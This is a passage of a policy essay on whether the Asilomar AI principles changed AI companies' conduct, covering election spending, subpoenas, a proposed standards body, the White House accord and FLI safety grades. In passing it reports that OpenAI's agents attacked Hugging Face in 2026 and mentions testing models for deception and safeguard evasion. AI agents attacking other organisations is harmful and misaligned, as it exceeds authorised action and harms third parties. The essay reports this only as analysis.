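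Altman's position has also changed. In May 2023 he told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. On 9 September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. People may change their minds, and the political climate changed too, but a legislator who relied on Altman's 2023 testimony would have found him opposed to licensing when it was time to act.

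### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI, and its two founders gave a combined $50 million.

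Groups that want stronger safeguards also raised money, much of it from Anthropic. They spent slightly more on federal candidates, according to a CNBC count reported by UA.News.

| Spending up to 20 October 2026 | Leading the Future network | Groups for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total | About $34 million | $39 million |

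Both sides spent most heavily on Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. One of Leading the Future's committees spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary by 35% to 39%. OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act in December, but money from its president helped to defeat Bores.

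OpenAI replied that the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. This deserves to be taken seriously, because if Altman's personal signature on the Asilomar principles does not commit OpenAI, Brockman's personal donation doesn't either. But both are evidence about the company, because both men run it. Brockman also signed the White House's AI accord on OpenAI's behalf, so he has promised safeguards as the company's representative but paid as an individual to defeat people who would require them. By October he had told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

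The money bought less than its donors hoped. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost in November, though dozens in safer races won. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that safety groups also had mixed results.

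Election results may be the wrong measure of Leading the Future's influence, however. The group copied its model from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the model as building a huge fund, punishing a few opponents and rewarding friends in both parties. The model works by deterrence. If a legislator drops a safety bill because of what happened to Bores, the super PAC has influenced the law without spending anything in that legislator's district, so the influence won't appear in spending records. Anthropic's $15 million was partly an attempt to remove this fear, but candidates also learned from it that they may need an AI company's money to survive spending by a rival company.

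Lawful election spending doesn't subvert the political process merely because the sums are large, or Anthropic would be as guilty as Brockman. Concealment is worse, because voters can't discount an advertisement if they don't know who paid for it. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Nobody has proved the allegation. HR NEWS notes that opposing groups also have a transparency problem.

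### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three employees that had campaigned for SB 53. Calvin wrote in October that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed other non-profit critics, including the Midas Project, a small watchdog.

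OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the demands arose from Musk's lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding organisations that opposed its restructuring. Calvin denied that Musk had any part in Encode's work.

Kwon's explanation justifies some of what OpenAI did, but not asking about SB 53. A company facing a lawsuit for billions of dollars may reasonably ask whether its opponent is funding critics who appear independent, and a subpoena is a normal way to find out. But Musk's lawsuit concerned OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and messages to legislators about a safety bill would have done little to settle it. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the episode didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

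The subpoena to Encode is the clearest evidence against the companies' political conduct. An organisation with three employees can't easily afford to fight a subpoena from one of the world's richest start-ups. People who expect their messages to legislators to be subpoenaed will write fewer of them, and principle 3 depends on people being willing to have those conversations. Whatever its purpose, the subpoena did not stop Encode from campaigning or SB 53 from becoming law.

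### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis made the most detailed proposal of any signatory, calling for the United States to set up a standards body to test frontier models. He wrote that developers were "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *‘Future is not yet written’*) and that AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it.

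His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. ANI's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* sets out how the new body would work:

1. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.
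2. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

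Altman called Hassabis's plan "a thoughtful proposal". The plan is good evidence that the companies honored principle 3, since Hassabis offered legislators a specific way for a regulator to keep his own products off the market. It would also provide some of the public control called for in the 2025 statement, which he is not known to have endorsed.

The plan has weaknesses. The industry would provide most of the money, which could make the body reluctant to fail its largest funders' models. The tests come before release, so they would not cover models that a company uses only internally. ITPro also doubted that foreign developers, especially Chinese ones, would accept an American examiner when the only incentive was access to the American market. Hassabis hoped that the body would be a starting point for international standards, but until those exist, one country would decide which superintelligence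 was safe enough for everyone.

AI companies also supported outside checks at state level by backing California's SB 813, a bill for independent organisations to verify AI systems. In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Companies give up less by supporting such a bill than by submitting to a regulator, because they can usually accept an auditor they choose and pay. Their support still shows that they don't oppose every rule.

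### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brockman signed for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Musk for his own company, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Only Musk is a confirmed signatory of the Asilomar principles. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign.

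The one-page accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should receive reports from both. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It sets no consequences for breaches (MercoPress, 2026, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*) and, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or testing method. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety".

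The accord might still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord could be an easy target. Such a case would depend on the political will of the commission, whose chairman also helps lead the administration's AI task force. The promise to set standards together also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

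On 3 December the companies and the White House added deadlines to the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines make the accord much easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether Musk's company has hired an auditor.

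The accord can be seen as a success for principle 3, because an administration that had dismissed fears of AI as "a hoax" endorsed outside audits after talking to the industry. It can also be seen as a way to avoid regulation, since Trump had promised earlier the same day never to "stifle" AI. Both are probably true. The accord allows that "over time" it may make sense to turn its four layers into law, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of them. If the companies that signed the accord lobby against a law with the same content, it will be hard to believe they meant to improve the political process rather than delay it.

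### The verdicts on principles 23, 17 and 3

On the strict reading, principle 23 can't be tested yet, because no company has built superintelligence. On the broad reading, the signatories' companies have partly kept it. They say they are working for everyone, they have made today's systems widely available, and Hassabis has proposed standards that could become international. But OpenAI and Google have asked the American government to help America win, and none of the companies has given people outside its country any say over what it builds. The verdict would become "broken" if a company reserved its most capable system for one government or for itself to dominate others.

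Read strictly, Principle 17 covers only the power that comes from controlling advanced AI, and outsiders can't test whether companies respect it. Most of the evidence is about ordinary money and lawyers. The nearest example of the power itself came in May 2025, when an xAI employee changed the instructions of the company's chatbot, Grok, which then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and began to publish the instructions. The change briefly altered the political content of answers to a very large audience, and outsiders noticed only because the result was so clumsy, so they would probably miss a subtler change.

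On the broad reading, the companies partly kept principle 17. They mostly used lawful means that were also open to their opponents, who spent just as much. OpenAI's subpoenas are the main reason for judging the principle only partly kept. The donations to Leading the Future are a weaker reason, because Brockman gave as an individual and is not a confirmed signatory.

Principle 3 is also untestable on the strict reading, because it expresses a hope that no company could violate. On the broad reading, the companies partly kept it. Altman and Hassabis have talked to legislators often and sometimes offered rules that would restrict their own companies. But a healthy exchange also requires that legislators can rely on what they hear and that critics aren't afraid to write to them. OpenAI fell short on both counts. It has since called for mandatory rules, and it could do better by supporting a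 specific federal bill and still supporting it when it comes to a vote.

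## Did the principles themselves change anything?

OpenAI called for mandatory rules in September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked another company. The attack explains this change of position much better than the Asilomar principles, which OpenAI's chief executive had signed nine years earlier. Conduct that matches the principles is therefore not enough to show that they had an effect.

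A decision that cites the principles as a reason would be good evidence that they changed something, and so would a later document that copies wording found only in them. Another good sign would be a signatory who changed course after someone reminded him of what he had signed. If there are no such cases, a fallback is to check whether companies run by signatories behaved differently from similar companies run by other people.

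The earlier Asilomar conference, in 1975, had a strong and visible effect. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that the scientists there recommended physical and biological barriers to contain organisms with recombinant DNA. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, so a laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grant. No funder is known to have done the same with the AI principles.

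### What California endorsed

California made the clearest official use of the principles. In April 2018 State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced ACR 215, a resolution supporting the 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. The Assembly adopted it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reported that the Senate vote was unanimous.

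The signatures helped Kiley present his case. "The heads of AI at Facebook and Google and Apple are signatories," he told Techwire, also mentioning Musk and Stephen Hawking. This documented effect was on legislators, not on the companies whose leaders had signed.

A concurrent resolution records the opinion of both houses of the legislature. The governor doesn't sign it, and it creates no duties, rights or penalties. FLI's headline therefore slightly overstates the endorsement, since the legislature endorsed the principles but the rest of the state government took no position.

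Five years later, Assembly Member Josh Hoover introduced ACR 96, which is nearly identical. Its only instruction is that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies to the author, according to the text in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023. It then went to the Senate's judiciary committee, and Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) lists no further action. AGORA gives it an enactment date of 30 November 2024. California's two-year legislative session ended that day, so the entry probably records the end of the session as a vote by mistake.

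The legislators also read more into the principles than they contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis of ACR 96, says the principles are meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, but none of the 23 mentions profits. The same analysis lists no organisation for or against the resolution. A year later, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans. The resolution imposed no duties, so these companies presumably didn't expect it to affect them.

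In the findings at the start of SB 53, passed in 2025, the legislature credited a working group that Governor Newsom had convened. Documented influence normally takes the form of this kind of credit. The 2018 vote may still have made later AI bills seem more normal.

### Similar texts and older sources

Organisations published so many AI principles in the late 2010s that researchers began to survey them. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents and found that they converged on five themes: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found eight common themes in 36 prominent documents. In an interview quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Fjeld said that documents had been "coming out hot and heavy" from companies, governments and advocacy groups when her team started.

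The Asilomar principles came earlier than most of these, and Blue and Hogan cite Fjeld's survey to argue that Asilomar set the agenda for later principles. But coming earlier is weak evidence of influence, because people who think about the same technology often list the same worries.

A mention of safety is weak evidence that a company's principles drew on Asilomar. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that they did. If 95% of texts that drew on Asilomar mention safety, and 85% of other texts do too, then finding a mention of safety raises the chance only to 32% (0.3 × 0.95 divided by the sum of 0.3 × 0.95 and 0.7 × 0.85). A clause on recursive self-improvement would be much stronger evidence. If 40% of texts that drew on Asilomar had one, against 2% of other texts, finding it would raise the chance from 30% to 90%.

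Google's 2018 AI principles contain no clear sign of Asilomar's influence. They cover safety, bias, privacy and accountability, but not superintelligence or races between developers, and Pichai did not mention Asilomar when he announced them. They also have another well-documented cause, the employee revolt over Project Maven.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019. One of them says that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", which is very close to Asilomar's principle 6. But engineers had been writing about safety over a system's whole life for decades, and a 1990s international standard for electronic safety systems was built around a "safety lifecycle". The OECD text also doesn't mention the Asilomar list, and it leaves out everything unusual about it, such as superintelligence and self-improving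 systems.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the best candidate for something the principles influenced. It covers avoiding a race that compromises safety, as principle 5 does, and benefiting all humanity, as principle 23 does. Altman and Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI, both signed the principles. But both ideas were older than the principles. OpenAI had announced in December 2015 that it wanted to benefit "humanity as a whole", and researchers at Oxford had published a model of AI developers racing and skimping on safety in 2013.

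The Charter and the Asilomar principles may well have drawn on the same earlier work. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which developers should build superintelligence only for "the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". Asilomar's principle 23, titled "Common Good", uses nearly the same words, and Bostrom was at the conference. This is about as good as textual evidence gets, and it shows that Bostrom's work influenced the principles. Someone who compared only the Charter and the principles could easily credit Asilomar with ideas that both had borrowed.

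### Whose words do critics use?

FLI itself made the best-known attempt to use the principles against AI developers. In its 2023 pause letter, it quoted principle 20 on managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" and said this was not happening. Principle 5 would have been a better choice, since the letter was about a "dangerous race". It is hard to show that a particular laboratory broke principle 20. FLI also addressed AI laboratories in general rather than those whose leaders had signed in 2017. No developer is known to have paused in response.

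Other people who tried to hold these companies to their commitments cited the companies' own statements rather than the Asilomar principles. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 reminded Pichai of the company's old motto, "Don't be evil". In his lawsuit, Musk relied on what he said OpenAI's founders had promised about its non-profit purpose, although he and Altman had both signed the Asilomar principles.

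The most dramatic case is the OpenAI board's removal of Altman in November 2023. Two of the four directors who made the decision, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, had signed the principles, as had Altman. In its announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the directors and appealed to OpenAI's mission, but it did not mention Asilomar. Altman was back within a week, and McCauley left the board. She and another former director, Helen Toner, later wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

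Critics had good reason to prefer these other texts. A company can't easily disown its own motto or charter, and a court may enforce a promise to donors. The Asilomar principles don't belong to any company, and a chief executive can say he signed them as an individual.

### What the organisers say now

The Future of Life Institute still describes the principles on its website as "broadly recognized as formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance, but the page gives no examples. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, prepared for a US Senate event, ranks them among the "earliest and most influential" frameworks of their kind.

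He has been much less positive about what companies do voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), which graded AI companies in July 2025, quotes him as concluding that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and that only legally binding standards would help. A year later he said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

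These statements are consistent if the principles influenced what people wrote about AI but not how companies built it. FLI's criticism of self-regulation is more persuasive than its claim of influence, because it has an interest in saying its own text mattered. The criticism is awkward for an organisation that once collected thousands of signatures for a voluntary list.

### How the AI Safety Index works

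The Future of Life Institute has published the AI Safety Index since December 2024. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) describes the index as a way to put companies under "reputational pressure" and help outsiders tell real safety measures from "empty commitments". The index is also the most convenient way to compare signatories' companies with others.

The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. FLI's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against each other. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator.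 FLI converted the grades to numbers on the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

| Company | Signatory in charge? | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None confirmed | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Altman | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | None confirmed | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
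| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | None confirmed | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | None confirmed | Not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Musk | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | None confirmed | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | None confirmed | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

"None confirmed" leaves open that a leader signed, and Meta falls under it because LeCun never ran the company.

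None of the index's 37 indicators concerns the Asilomar principles. The index does record whether companies joined other voluntary efforts, including the safety commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and whether they endorsed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence. So even FLI probably doesn't regard the principles as a standard companies still have to meet.

### Do signatories' companies do better?

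At first glance, companies led by a signatory score higher. In Summer 2026, the three companies with a signatory in charge averaged 1.65, and the other six averaged 1.09. The gap was also about half a point in both 2025 editions.

The gap disappears when only American-owned companies are compared. This comparison is fairer because four of the six other companies are Chinese or French, with different laws and habits of disclosure. The remaining two, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 1.99 in Summer 2026, higher than the signatories' 1.65. They were also slightly ahead in both earlier editions. This result is fragile too, because it rests on only two companies and depends entirely on Anthropic's high grade.

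Chance could also have produced the original gap. Of the 84 ways to choose three companies out of nine, 17, or about one in five, give an average at least as high as that of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

xAI is the most informative case, because Musk had a freer hand there than Hassabis or Altman had at their companies. It has the lowest grade of any American company in the table, and in 2026 it failed to answer FLI's survey for the first time. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If signing had a strong effect on what a leader does, xAI is where it should have shown.

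The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Signatories lead two of these companies, and the other two have no confirmed signatory in charge, so signing made no visible difference on this point. In existential safety, the area closest to what set the Asilomar list apart, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F.

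The index is itself an imperfect measure. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell back to 0.47 within a year. Its conduct may have changed, but so did the panel and the indicators, and these swings are as large as the gap between signatories and the rest. Companies also earn credit for answering FLI's survey, which rewards openness towards FLI in particular. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, but Meta had done the same with Llama and came fourth.

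FLI wrote the principles, selects the indicators and chooses the reviewers. Stuart Russell, who has served on the panel in all three editions in the table, signed the principles. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, a non-profit whose general counsel OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. FLI says that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but Revanur's position looks very much like one. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether hers were unusually harsh. OpenAI still came second, and xAI failed even though Musk had once given FLI $10 million, so there is no obvious sign that the grades favored FLI's allies or penalized its opponents.

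Even a better index couldn't settle whether the principles changed anything, because a leader's existing views could explain both the signature and the grade. The ideal test would compare leaders who attended the conference with leaders who were equally worried about AI in 2016 but happened to miss it. Amodei is the closest comparison, but he attended and differs from the signatories only in having no confirmed signature.

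### Respectability, or credit for nothing?

The principles may have had effects that indexes and citations don't measure. In 2017 many researchers still found it awkward to talk about catastrophic risks from AI. The list made the subject easier to raise because it mentioned "existential risks" alongside privacy, and because LeCun and the heads of several laboratories had signed it. For example, those names allowed Kiley, a state legislator, to bring up superintelligence in a resolution without sounding eccentric.

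This is plausible, but the effect was probably small for the people who mattered most. Altman had written in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Legg had been warning about extinction since at least 2011, so neither needed a group statement to give him courage. Many of the same people had also signed FLI's 2015 letter on beneficial AI, which had already had some of this effect.

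The conference surely helped people get to know each other, and some of them later cooperated on safety or signed further statements together. This suggests that the meeting mattered, but not that the principles did, since Amodei would have met the same people even if FLI had published nothing afterwards.

Blue and Hogan call the principles "a harmful diversion" that drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage that AI was already doing, such as surveillance and discrimination. They point out that prominent critics of the industry, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, neither attended the 2017 conference nor signed the principles. They also quote Paul Berg, an organiser of the 1975 conference, who thought scientists from publicly funded institutions had to lead such efforts because "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate a field.

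Berg's warning applies well to AI. Most of the 1975 participants worked with public money, so a public funder could turn their advice into rules. The companies that now lead AI research don't depend on grants, so no funder can impose rules on them in the same way.

The charge of diversion is weaker. Only five of the 23 principles are in the section on longer-term issues, and several of the others deal with problems that already existed in 2017, such as privacy and the use of AI in courts. Some of the article's details are also unreliable. It says the conference had more than 1,000 participants, while the organisers' list has well over a hundred.

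The more serious accusation is that companies received credit for an endorsement that required nothing of them. In its 2018 announcement, FLI said that research leaders at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles, but it did not address what those companies had done since signing. Kiley, a legislator, gave them the same credit in his remark to Techwire.

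The credit would have done real damage only if it had gained the companies something, such as a weaker or later law. Blue and Hogan don't identify a law that the principles delayed. California endorsed the list in 2018 and still passed SB 53 seven years later, and its attorney general sued OpenAI in 2026. Signing seems to have required little of the companies and gained them little. If FLI had never published its list, Altman, Hassabis and Musk would probably have run their companies much as they have.

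## When do declarations without penalties change behaviour?

The Asilomar principles may have had little effect because of their wording, or because such declarations seldom have much effect. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and faces no penalty if it proves false. Cheap talk can change behaviour, but mostly when the speakers already have some reason to keep their word.

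### Two labs and a declaration

Suppose that two AI labs each sign a declaration of care before choosing whether to finish or skip their safety tests. The table gives one lab's payoff in two different games, counting profit, reputation and the risk of disaster.

| Game | The lab's choice | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| | Cut corners | 4 | 2 |
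| Stag hunt | Be careful | 4 | 1 |
| | Cut corners | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that cuts corners scores 1 point more whatever its rival does. Even if each lab fully believes the other's promise, it expects 3 points for keeping its own and 4 for breaking it, so the declaration doesn't change its choice.

A penalty above 1 for cutting corners, whether in fines, lost customers or lost reputation, would make being careful the better choice for a lab whatever its rival does. A lab will also consider its chance of getting caught. If outsiders notice only one breach in five, the penalty has to be above 5 to have the same effect.

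The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Here a lab does better by being careful if its rival is careful (a payoff of 4 instead of 3), and by cutting corners if its rival cuts corners (2 instead of 1). Care is therefore the better choice when *p*, the probability that the rival is careful, is above one half. If a declaration raises *p* from 40% to 60%, the lab's better choice changes from cutting corners (worth 2.4 on average, against 2.2 for care) to being careful (2.8 against 2.6), without any need for punishment.

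Trust is harder to build among several labs. Suppose a lab has five rivals, and the benefit of being careful is lost if any one of them cuts corners. The chance that all five are careful then has to be at least one half, so if they choose independently, each has to be about 87% likely to be careful. A list that one major developer hasn't signed is unlikely to produce that much confidence.

It is unclear which game AI developers are playing. A disaster at one lab could bring strict rules and public anger on all of them, which makes cutting corners alone less attractive and the situation more like a stag hunt. A huge prize for finishing first makes it more like a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's refusal to pause alone is consistent with either, because a lone careful lab gets only 1 in both games. If a lab cut corners while confident that all its rivals were being careful, that would suggest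 a prisoner's dilemma, but developers know too little about each other to have that confidence.

### Would a cheat sign too?

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann raised a serious objection to the idea that talk builds trust. In the stag hunt above, a lab that has already decided to cut corners gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival isn't, so it will sign a declaration of care to encourage its rival to be careful. A lab that means to be careful will sign as well. The rival therefore can't infer the signer's intentions from a signature and has no reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

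Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin discussed the objection in their 1996 survey, *Cheap Talk*. They call a statement self-committing if the speaker would want to act on it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. A declaration of care in the stag hunt is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument had force but still expected talk to help a good deal. This seems reasonable, because a lab that expects its rival to believe its declaration earns 4 by honoring it and 3 by breaking it. The lab has reason to cheat, as Aumann described, only if it doubts that its rival will believe it.

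Experiments partly support Aumann's objection, but they also show that cheap talk can still help when players have a motive to mislead each other. Russell Cooper and colleagues reported in 1992 that pairs playing a stag hunt almost always reached the better outcome if both could send a message first. But in their game, a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the partner did, so nobody had a motive to mislead. Gary Charness added that motive in an experiment published in 2000. Messages still worked well when players sent them before choosing, but much less well when players sent them afterwards. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found in 2001 that talk was less effective when players had something to gain by misleading each other.

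These players were also discussing one specific choice they were about to make. The Asilomar signatories endorsed 23 principles, most of which did not describe a choice they would face.

### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile only for someone who has the intention it conveys. In the stag hunt, a lab that plans to cut corners gains only 1 by persuading its rival to be careful (3 instead of 2), while a careful lab gains 2 (4 instead of the 2 it gets if both cut corners). If sending a persuasive signal reduced a lab's payoff by 1.5, only the careful lab would benefit from sending it. The careful lab would end up with 2.5 and the other with 1.5, compared with 2 for either if both cut corners and neither signalled.

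A signal of good intent doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, because a cheat would give up more to send it than a careful lab would. A cheat that persuades its rival to be careful gains 2 (4 instead of 2), while a careful lab ends up only 1 better off than if both had cut corners. Giving someone else the power to impose a loss later, for example through a binding contract or a regulator, does help in that game.

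The best signals are harder to send for a lab that has something to hide. Anyone can sign an open letter in a minute. Letting METR's staff work inside the company, as Anthropic did in October 2026, is a serious danger for a careless developer but only a nuisance for a careful one.

### Do codes influence the people who write software?

The model assumes that labs calculate their advantage, but a declaration could also work by reminding individuals of what they already believe. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. They showed a randomly chosen half the ACM code and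 said that the company's culture was based on it. They told the other half only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most of them drawn from dilemmas that programmers had described online.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios. For example, 27 of the 29 students who saw the code would have stayed late at work instead of taking the company's data home, as would 32 of the 34 who didn't see it.

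The study by McNamara and colleagues was too small to rule out a moderate effect. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same option, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions tested. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect.

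News stories may have had more influence. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. Those 19 may already have cared more about ethics. But if the effect is real, a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack would probably make engineers at an AI developer more careful than a copy of the Asilomar principles would.

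### The chemical industry's promise

Responsible Care is a closer comparison, because companies made the promise. The main American chemical trade association launched the programme in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

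King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that the facilities reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals, and adjusted for each facility's size and type of product.

Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study period. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme didn't help its members improve than that it slowed their improvement.

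Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Any member could have published an accurate graph of falling pollution and credited Responsible Care, and only the comparison with non-members shows that this would have been misleading. The programme may have affected companies outside it, however. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, possibly because Responsible Care drew critics' attention to them.

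*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three standard explanations for such failures. Bad performers join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), members make the commitment publicly but skip the work (moral hazard), and companies that do nothing still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free riding). The Asilomar list was vulnerable to all three, since anyone could sign and nobody checked what signatories did afterwards.

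The American nuclear industry did better. According to the political scientist Joseph Rees, its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could report its findings on a bad plant to the federal regulator. It had done so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear operators, and they competed less with each other, so the threat of punishment may not explain the whole difference. But in Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also describes effective self-regulation programmes in general as ones that use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government rules, evaluate members impartially, and give them a forum for revising the rules.

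### Why a treaty might work in Chile and fail elsewhere

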